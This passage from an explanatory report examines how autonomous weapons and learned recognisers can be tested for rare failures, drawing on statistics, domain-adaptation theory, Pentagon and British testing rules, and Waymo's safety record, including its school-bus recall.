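| 1% | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 10% | 11 | 101 | 501 |

More trials under the old profile only improve the estimate of $p$. If the army ran a hundred times as many, and all 3 million engagements were clean, it could put $p$ below 1 in a million. The total would fall from 11 to 10 per 10,000, and the army would still have no measurement of $f$.

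Since $f$ cannot exceed 100%, the total cannot exceed $p + q$. The army could therefore make a claim without measuring $f$ if it could show that novel encounters are rare enough. To claim a total of 2 in 10,000, it would have to show that at most about 1 encounter in 10,000 is novel. To claim 2 in 100, it could allow a hundred times as many, so a small mismatch matters much less when the claim is modest.

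### Estimating what the log has missed

It may seem impossible to estimate how often unseen things will turn up, but there is a simple way to do it. According to the statistician I. J. Good, whose account *STADS* (2018) relays, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

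$$\hat q = \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of observations}}$$

Suppose the brigade uses reconnaissance video to log 2,000 vehicles on the road and sorts them into kinds. Twenty kinds appear only once, including a hearse, a combine harvester and a tractor towing a boat. The estimate is that about 1% (20/2,000) of later vehicles will be of a kind not in the log.

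To see why this works, we can imagine each of the 2,000 vehicles in turn as the last to arrive. It would have been of a new kind only if the log contained no other vehicle like it. That is true of 20 vehicles, so the last arrival is of a new kind about 1% of the time.

The brigade can collect this evidence without launching a drone, because it only has to watch the road. But the estimate gives only the share of unseen kinds, not how the drone would behave when it meets one. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $q$ is 1%, the total failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

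The estimate also depends on what the brigade counts as a kind. If it sorts vehicles only into trucks, cars and tractors, it will see every kind many times and the estimate will be zero. If it also distinguishes load, paint, light, weather and camera angle, nearly every vehicle will be the only one of its kind and the estimate will approach 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports the same problem in movement data from wearable sensors. The 1,533 short recordings covered 14 activities, but adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised the number of distinct situations to 78. When the situations were divided still more finely, the paper estimated that about 95% of what the device would meet in use fell into situations with fewer than five examples.

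Two vehicles should count as the same kind only if the drone responds to them in the same way. But nobody knows in advance which differences matter to a learned component, so the brigade cannot tell whether its 1% is based on the right kinds.

Testers can also apply the idea to failures instead of situations. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next trial will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. This bound stays valid however often testers check it, unlike the bound from an ordinary test, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next one had less than a 10%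 chance of producing a new kind of failure.

An army would want a figure much lower than 10%. If the drone has never failed in testing, any failure would be of a new kind, so supporting a figure of 1 in 10,000 would again take at least 30,000 engagements without a failure.

Li and colleagues' method also requires test cases that come from the conditions of use, or that differ from them in a known way. If red-cross trucks make up 1 in 1,000 encounters on the road and 1 in 10 in the tests, testers can correct for this by counting each failure with such a truck as a hundredth of a failure. They cannot correct for the caged pickup, because the tests had no chance of including one. If civilians start welding cages onto their vehicles in September, an estimate from the August log will still be 1%, even when a fifth of the vehicles on the road have them.

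Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method also ignores how severe a failure is, so it counts a wasted drone the same as an attack on a bus full of refugees. They add that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

### When fixing every failure hardly helps

Testers usually fix the failures they find. How much safer this makes a system depends on how many different causes the failures have. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary self-driving cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and drives a billion test miles, so each meets about 1,000 surprises.

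| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Seen during the test | All of them, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after all fixes | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the right-hand column, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful repairs improve safety by 1%. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that many different rare events together make up a large part of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a company may never make its vehicles acceptably safe by driving them and fixing each failure. An army uses the same method when it retrains its drone after each wrong attack.

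The two cars have the same failure rate before the repairs, but their Good–Turing estimates differ. With 100 kinds of surprise, the testers will have seen hardly any kind just once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so about 99% of future surprises will also be of new kinds. An army could calculate the same estimate from its own list of failures. If nearly every failure has a different cause, the army should expect that fixing those causes will prevent few future failures.

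Whether real roads are heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide put a question mark after the phrase. They might be, because ordinary things combine in so many ways. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The training data for any decent self-driving car will include people, poles and stop signs, but the car must respond differently to these two combinations. It should drive on after stopping for the pedestrian, but wait for the road worker. Ten features with five possible values each allow nearly 10 million combinations. Sparrow and colleagues think it is impossible to test even a representative sample of the combinations an autonomous system can face.

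Koopman also argues that robotaxi companies have in effect conceded the point, because after spending tens of billions of dollars they still rely on remote staff to help cars out of odd situations. This is suggestive, but a company steadily resolving a small number of surprises would also need remote staff until it finished. Remote help also works only if the car recognises that it needs help, and Koopman considers learned components prone to overconfidence in odd situations. A drone whose communications are jammed cannot get remote help at all.

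### What theory requires

Learned components often do cope with things they have not met before, so it would be useful to know when they can be relied on to do so. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on the error of a classifier that learned from one kind of data and then has to work on another. Leaving out an allowance for limited samples, it is

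$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + g + \lambda$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the classifier's error rates on the old and new data. Any two classifiers that the training method could have produced will disagree on some share of the old pictures and some share of the new ones, and $g$ is the largest possible difference between those two shares. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total of old and new error rates that any one of these classifiers can achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, none of them handles both roads well, so training on the old road cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new one.

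With an old error of 2%, a gap of 5% and a $\lambda$ of 3%, the drone would misclassify at most 10% of vehicles on the new road. That guarantee is far weaker than 1 in 10,000. The allowance for limited samples raises the bound further, and it grows with the flexibility of the classifiers. If the classifiers can fit every possible labelling of some set of a million pictures, and there are a million pictures from each road, the allowance is about 21. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is then useless.

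Better mathematics would not remove the need for data from the new road. Estimating $g$ requires pictures from that road, and estimating $\lambda$ requires correctly labeled ones. The army has no such pictures before the first civilian welds on a cage.

A better training method would not remove the need for assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method using labelled old data and unlabelled new data can guarantee success without assuming that the two sets of data look similar and that some single classifier does well on both. Assuming that the correct label for any given picture stays the same does not help.

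One of their examples uses points on a ruler and classifiers that split the ruler at a single cut-off. The old points are at the odd marks and all belong to class 0, while the new points are at the even marks and all belong to class 1. No mark has two labels, but the two sets are so finely interleaved that a single cut-off can barely separate them. A classifier that is perfect on the old points therefore gets nearly all the new ones wrong.

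Real pictures are rarely this contrived, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice. But to claim in advance that the drone will handle caged pickups, an army has to assume something about how the new vehicles resemble the old ones, and it cannot check that assumption by running trials with the old ones.

### How much accuracy falls

Experiments can measure the effect of a particular change. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested software that spots drones in camera images. It used pairs of synthetic scenes that were identical except for the weather, so any difference in accuracy came from the weather's effect on the picture. The score combines the share of drones the software finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Snow cut the score by 8.2 percentage points when a rough location was enough, and by 12.2 points when the software had to outline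 the drone precisely. Rain had a moderate effect, and falling leaves had almost none.

Most of the additional errors in bad weather were missed drones, and false detections hardly became more common, even in snow and fog. If the attack drone's recogniser behaved in the same way, snow would mostly make the brigade miss targets. It could still lead to unintended engagements if the drone had to see something in order to hold back. For example, a recogniser that misses faint objects in snow might also miss the red cross on a truck.

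*SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors that look for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. It tested each detector on pictures that resembled its training data and on pictures that did not, and every detector did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Even the model that held up best on a lenient score, RF-DETR-L, fell from 0.880 to 0.799. Most of the models from two popular families of fast detectors scored well on familiar pictures but lost much more on unfamiliar ones. Fast detectors are also the natural choice for a drone's small computer. An army that chose its detector by its score on familiar pictures could therefore have picked one that does much worse on unfamiliar ones.

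Someone had to choose snow and unfamiliar minefields as test conditions. The experiments measure the failure rate in those conditions and give a rough idea of how large a drop in performance can be. But the brigade cannot predict from a 12-point drop in snow how cages will affect performance.

### An enemy looks for the untested case

An enemy who finds a condition in which the drone fails will create it as often as possible, unlike the civilians who weld on cages, who are not trying to fool the software. The enemy then largely chooses $q$, the share of encounters that are novel. If the drone fails in 10% of novel encounters and the enemy raises their share from 1% to 50%, the total failure rate rises from eleven to about 500 times the tested rate. How often a trick appears in peacetime tests therefore does not indicate how often it will appear in war.

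US Marines quickly found such tricks in a test described in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which draws on a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the sensor without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

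If the eight attempts had been independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the system misses such tricks more than about 69% of the time. They weren't quite independent, since some of the Marines worked in pairs, but there is little doubt that the system was bad at detecting these tricks. Six more days of observing Marines walk would hardly have helped. People do not normally somersault towards a sensor, but soldiers who learn that somersaulting works will do it every time.

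Scharre cautions that the test does not indicate what such systems could do by 2023, and a current detector might well notice a moving cardboard box. The enemy can then look for another way to evade it. In 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers, though it is unclear whether this saved any aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on it, as reported in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). Moore worried that an army might take six months to retrain its models, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day.

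Retraining can also make the drone more dangerous to civilians. If the enemy disguises supply trucks as farm vehicles and the engineers teach the drone to attack the disguised trucks, it will probably attack more real farm vehicles. Testers can look for weaknesses before the enemy does, for example in simulation, but they have to guess which tricks the enemy will think of and can afford.

### Whether broader training solves the problem

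Many of these worries come from recognisers trained on a narrow set of pictures, like those from the six days of walking Marines. Developers now often start with a model trained on a huge and varied collection of pictures, then train it further for the task. That collection may include cages, tarpaulins and tractors in thousands of settings, which gives the model a much better chance of recognising a pickup with a cage as a pickup.

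If this is right, it matters a great deal. When 1% of encounters are novel, reducing $f$ from 10% to 1% lowers the total rate from eleven times the tested rate to twice that rate. No number of further trials under the old profile could lower it that much.

The evidence that broad training helps is mixed, however. RF-DETR-L, which did best in SULAND v2, builds on a broadly trained image model, but versions of Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, also kept most of their accuracy. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied how to detect vehicles from the air in regions that the training data did not cover. Its method, which adapts a detector to the new region using synthetic pictures, beat broadly trained detectors by more than 50%. Adapting to the region apparently helped more than broad training, but nobody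 can adapt a detector to a condition that has not appeared yet. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even large models built for aerial and satellite pictures may perform well under some changes and badly under others.

An army could also try to measure how well a broad model handles surprises. It might ask people who had no part in the training to invent 300 situations, keep them secret from the developers, and stage each one once. If the drone caused no unintended engagements, the army could conclude with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 1% for surprises of the kind these people invent. This seems a much better use of 300 trials than more passes down the supply road. But to apply the figure in war, the army must assume that the surprises there will be about as hard for the drone as the invented ones.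 That might be reasonable for changes in weather or civilian habits. The assumption is much harder to defend when an enemy creates the surprises, because the enemy may be able to download the same broadly trained model and test disguises on it before painting any trucks.

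## How autonomous weapons are tested and what the rules require

An army that wants to stage 300 invented surprises has to fit them into a test programme that mostly serves other purposes. In the United States, the manufacturer of a weapon like the jammed drone tests it first. The weapon then goes through developmental and operational tests before senior officials decide whether to field it. The more closely a test resembles real war, the fewer times the army can repeat it.

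### From single parts to live trials

The Department of Defense's nonbinding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing a few components at first. Testers of a drone might begin with the target detector and the camera that feeds it, then test larger groups of components, and finally the whole drone. This makes faults easier to trace, but parts that work well separately can still fail together. For example, a detector that did well on sharp pictures may do badly when the engine shakes the camera.

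Live developmental tests take place on a closed range, where the test team plans everything the drone will encounter. Operational tests take place during a war game or training exercise, where ordinary soldiers use the drone. A tired soldier in the rain sometimes sets the drone's search area incorrectly, even if an engineer always gets it right.

Even a realistic exercise leaves out much of what could lead to unintended engagements. Range staff keep civilians away from live weapons, so a drone that would attack a family car may never encounter one in testing. Testers can park empty cars along the road, but these won't swerve, stop to pick people up or follow a military truck too closely.

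Complex weapons also undergo few live trials. Some of the best-known test counts come from American missile defence, where crews supervise the system but each interceptor uses its own sensor to find the incoming warhead. The US Missile Defense Agency credited THAAD, a system against shorter-range missiles, with 16 intercepts in 16 attempts between 2006 and August 2019. If those attempts were independent and resembled real attacks, they show with 95% confidence that THAAD succeeds at least 83% of the time. The interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles had hit their targets in 10 of 18 tests by May 2017. Under the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate is about 31% to 78%.

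Even these modest claims depend on which trials count. In the 1990s, an earlier version of THAAD missed its target six times in a row, then hit it twice before engineers redesigned the system. Including those attempts would lower THAAD's record to 18 hits in 24 attempts. Leaving them out is reasonable because the later interceptor was a different design, but a learned component may change as much in a month of retraining.

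None of these tests measured unintended engagements. Sixteen hits on 16 targets indicate how well an interceptor finds a warhead, but not what it would do near an airliner. An army's drone could have a perfect trial record, and the army could still know very little about the risk of unintended engagements, the failure that worries it most.

### Why a cleverer test plan is not enough

When testers have few flights, the standard way to choose them is design of experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan and use statistics to separate the effects. Suppose seven conditions, such as snow and dusk, are each either present or absent. There are 128 possible combinations, but eight well-chosen flights are enough to estimate how much each condition shortens the distance at which the drone recognises a truck.

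Using so few flights depends on the effects adding up. If snow causes a loss of 200 metres and dusk a loss of 300, testers assume that snow at dusk causes a loss of 500. A learned component may work well in snow and at dusk separately, but mistake a pickup with a tarpaulin for a military truck in snow at dusk. The eight flights would include that combination at most twice and perhaps not at all. Testers can add flights to look for such interactions, but seven conditions have 21 possible pairs and 35 possible triples.

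The Department of Defense guidebook lists dozens of real conditions, from sun angle and surface hardness to wildlife and the actions of friendly units, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. At one flight a minute, testing a trillion combinations would take about two million years.

Most combinations probably don't matter, and experimental design works for many weapons because engineers can tell which ones to skip. For autonomous systems, Sparrow and colleagues consider the space of situations too complex and nonlinear for the method to guarantee adequate coverage. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. The guidebook gives a similar reason for learned components, which may have no physical model that predicts their outputs. An engineer can use ballistics to interpolate between a shell's range at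 10°C and at 20°C, but no such theory predicts the drone's response to tarpaulins.

More realistic tests don't solve this problem either. According to the guidebook, operational tests are accurate but too slow and expensive to cover many situations, while methods that cover huge numbers of situations rely on simplifying assumptions. It therefore recommends combining simulation, mathematical analysis, live tests and a monitor on board the weapon. Testers then assemble the results into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. The guidebook does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success.

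Arguments of this kind have worked for other dangers that nobody could test directly. Sparrow and colleagues point to weapons containing explosives, which the Pentagon fields after analysts estimate that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 1 in a million or even 1 in 10 million. But chemists and engineers have a good theory of what sets off an explosive and can check it in the laboratory, whereas the drone's makers have no comparable theory of what makes it attack a pickup.

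Sparrow and colleagues recommend looking inside the software to find out why it acted as it did. If the drone attacks a truck with a red cross, it may have failed to detect the cross, misinterpreted it, or interpreted it correctly and still selected the truck as a target. A test that records only the attack cannot distinguish these cases, and fixing one may not fix the others. Better diagnosis would provide more information from each flight, but testers would still have to encounter the failure, or something close to it, first.

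### What "sufficient confidence" requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A test programme in which no one tries to fool the weapon would therefore fall short of the policy.

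The directive puts no number on this confidence, so it does not settle whether a manufacturer needs 300 engagements without an unintended one or 30,000. Officials are supposed to match the standard to the consequences of an unintended engagement, which should mean a higher standard for the evacuation road than for an empty stretch of sea. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering is also tasked with overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which suggests that the drafters expected someone to produce numbers eventually.

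Policymakers have good reasons not to set a single numerical standard for everything from small drones to ships. One unintended engagement in 1,000 might be tolerable for a weapon that shoots at incoming rockets over open ground but not for one that attacks trucks among civilians. Without a numerical standard for each weapon, however, two honest officials can disagree about whether it passed the same trials.

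Other requirements are more concrete. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. Engineers can test this well because it depends mainly on time and position. Testers also have to show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered after fielding, although a correction comes too late for anyone that behaviour has already harmed.

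Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. The weapon may need both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the countermeasures it faces later change substantially. A change from the supply road to the evacuation road could plausibly count, but the directive leaves "substantially" undefined.

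Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone qualifies if a pilot picks a particular truck and the software just follows it, but not if the brigade tells the drone to find any truck of a certain type, because under the directive a type of target is too general to count as the operator's selection. A drone that offers both modes needs the review. Weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks by hitting objects such as missiles and drones are also exempt if an operator supervises them and can stop them.

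The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so the developer still has to test the weapon. But with a waiver, the three senior officials do not have to check that the tests were adequate.

Soldiers often use weapons in ways that testers never considered. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. The crews could adjust their technique as they went. A brigade that sends a drone tested on roads into a village makes a similar change, but the drone's software has to adjust without human help. The directive requires commanders to use such weapons in line with their testing and approval, which would rule out using the drone in a village until someone had tested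 it in one.

### Test pictures the developer never sees

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for systems that use AI, has more detailed rules on data. Developers train the software on one set of pictures and tune it on a second set from the same source. Developers and testers share a third set so they can compare results. A fourth set, the independent test set, has no pictures in common with the others, and the developers never see it.

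The fourth set prevents developers from tuning the software to the exact test images. It must resemble real use but also contain out-of-distribution samples, meaning examples unlike the training data. Testers might add snow, a foreign make of truck or a pickup with a cage, and according to the manual the set should grow over time. This is the closest the rules come to requiring testers to invent surprises.

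What testers can learn from the set depends on how many unfamiliar pictures it contains, and the manual does not specify a share. Suppose it holds 10,000 pictures, 500 of them unfamiliar, and the recogniser gets 100 wrong, for an accuracy of 99%. If 50 of those errors are on unfamiliar pictures, the recogniser gets 10% of the unfamiliar pictures wrong, compared with about 0.5% of the familiar ones. Testers therefore need to report the two groups separately. Even from a perfect score on the 500 unfamiliar pictures, they could conclude only that the error rate is below about 0.6% for the kinds of unfamiliar pictures they chose.

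The test set can also become less reliable with reuse. If the recogniser fails, the developers retrain it and submit it again, and after enough rounds they may have tuned it to the hidden pictures without ever seeing them. New pictures help, but somebody has to collect and label them each time.

Developers often compress a recogniser so that it fits on the weapon's small computer. The manual tells testers to consider that compression can change the recogniser's answers. Testers must also allow for the possibility that training the same software twice on the same pictures will produce two different recognisers.

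The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces things like text and pictures. The department plans to add both once test procedures mature. The manual covers the drone's recogniser because it learned from labelled pictures. If a later model used reinforcement learning to choose its route of attack, or a language model to interpret the commander's orders, the manual would not cover those parts, which might well be harder to test than the recogniser.

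### When the software has to keep changing

Some experts think existing test methods work reasonably well for target-recognition software. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, compares three uses of learned components that need updates at very different speeds.

| Use | How soon the software has to change | How the board would test it |
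|---|---|---|
| Recognising tanks and other major equipment | Infrequently | Human testers check the system, much as they do now |
| Countering roadside bombs | Within days or hours | Automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results |
| Electronic warfare against an enemy that also adapts | Faster than people can react | Test limits on inputs and outputs in advance and let the software adapt within them |

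The board calls today's processes "generally adequate" for the first use. Its reasons are sensible: tanks change slowly, training pictures exist for different surroundings, with and without objects that might confuse the software, and testers can measure both missed targets and false alarms. An army can use ordinary testing to check whether its recogniser finds nine tanks out of ten.

The drone on the road only partly fits that description. Military trucks may change slowly, but in a war like Ukraine's, the cages, nets and decoys around them can change within weeks, so the drone is closer to the bomb-countering case. Measuring false alarms also does not by itself show that they are as rare as 1 in 10,000. Whatever the software recognises, showing that takes the 30,000 trials without a false alarm.

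The Defense Science Board expects the current approach to fail for software that has to change quickly, because it ties tests to fixed milestones in a weapon's development. The Board recommends continuous testing and monitoring, including after fielding. It also wants such software to detect when it meets something unlike its training data and alert an operator. A jammed drone cannot reach an operator, but it could break off the attack instead. Breaking off would help with caged pickups if the detector recognized them as unfamiliar. Testers would then have to measure how often the detector misses unfamiliar vehicles, but they could test it only on unfamiliar vehicles they had thought of.

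### How Britain does it

British rules put more weight on a written argument. Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence applies to military equipment generally, requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety). In November 2024 the ministry added Joint Service Publication 936, a directive on dependable AI. Under this directive, the main defence organisations appoint senior officers to answer for their use of AI.

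A safety case can make the developer write down an assumption that a trial report might never mention, such as "vehicles on this road will look like those in the training pictures". A reviewer who has recently been on the road can then object, although the safety case itself produces no evidence about caged pickups. The American guidebook also recommends assurance cases, so the two countries differ less in method than in how much approval depends on the argument.

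Britain also has a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. Lawyers in both countries need to know how the weapon behaves around civilians, so gaps in the test evidence leave their reviews incomplete.

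### The pressure to field weapons faster

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and yearly reviews after that. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update or how it would change the testing rules. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definitions matter for testing because they determine which weapons go to the senior officials.

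NSPM-11 also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, or by October 3, to be published only where appropriate. It requires officials to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is demanding because a weapon is mostly tested within its intended operating conditions.

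The memorandum argues mainly for adopting AI faster. According to the White House, earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy", while competitors kept deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations more precise, with less harm to civilians. On this view, delay leaves soldiers without that protection and commanders using less precise weapons.

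Other officials make the same case about particular threats. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to address an acquisition system that was not keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By December 2, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

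An army that tests a drone for two years may end up with excellent evidence about decoys that the enemy no longer uses. The drone should also be compared with whatever the army would use instead. If that is artillery, and one strike in 50 hits something unintended, the drone would need only about 150 test attacks without an unintended hit to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better under the test conditions. Requiring 30,000 such attacks before anyone may use the drone could then lead to avoidable deaths.

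The argument is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones over a base, where waiting is dangerous and most targets carry no people. Directive 3000.09 exempts many of these weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them. The argument is weaker for a drone that hunts trucks among civilians without a link to an operator. Its users would need to know how often the alternative goes wrong on the same road, and 150 attacks provide little evidence about rare vehicles such as ambulances.

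It is also doubtful that testing itself causes much of the delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that weapon programmes blamed delays partly on problems discovered during testing. Skipping the tests would leave those problems in the weapon. GAO suggests that better policies could let testers inform decisions earlier instead of reacting to a nearly finished design. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026), GAO found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and argued that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery.

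In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The office wrote the 2024 manual and would presumably have to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning and generative AI. With fewer staff, it may take longer to write them, at a time when NSPM-11 requires agencies to make the most advanced AI models available without delay.

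The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also short of people, with only three of its ten authorised posts filled as of February 2026, according to a GAO report described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials acknowledged that AI projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, Eisner (2026) reported in October in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects that GAO surveyed included target recognition and software for seeing through camouflage. Enemies will try to fool such software, so its testers need time to try new disguises and people who are good at inventing them.

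## What fleets in service and weapons in combat have shown

Each time a system is used in service, it in effect undergoes another trial. Robotaxis have now driven distances that no test fleet could have covered in 2016, and armies have used highly automated weapons in several wars. Such use involves real passers-by and real enemies, which test ranges mostly lack. But it provides evidence about reliability only if somebody notices the failures and records them.

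### What 271 million miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Kalra and Paddock's hundred test cars would have needed about 12 years to cover that distance.

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with those of human drivers in the same counties. The human figures come from police reports and cover passenger cars on ordinary streets, but not freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The approximate crash counts in the table follow from the reductions Waymo has published.

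| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

These differences are too large to be due to luck. Three crashes is a small number, but the expected number for this distance is still unlikely to be above nine, compared with 58 for human drivers.

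A poorly chosen benchmark could still make the comparison misleading. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's cars in Phoenix with human drivers in San Francisco would make the cars look much safer than they are. Waymo's weighting corrects much of this problem, but it does not adjust for time of day, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

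Kusano and colleagues published the largest peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they divided the crashes into eleven types and found the greatest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports a reduction of 96% for those crashes and 85% for suspected serious injuries.

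Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied reports of crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of the crashes to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Austin was the only city where Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference.

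Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. It has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for a fleet with no deaths. The first fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo was in January 2025, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. With one death, a fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

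If that collision is still the only fatal one, we can say with 95% confidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is below about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The human rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% to 20% chance of at most one fatal crash over the distance Waymo has driven. The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but the fatal crash data alone do not yet demonstrate it.

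### Failures that crash statistics leave out

Some of Waymo's failures became visible only after its cars had driven many miles. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

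Waymo updated its software and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, as Wilson reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). The filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed the problem.

The fix may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The regulator said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

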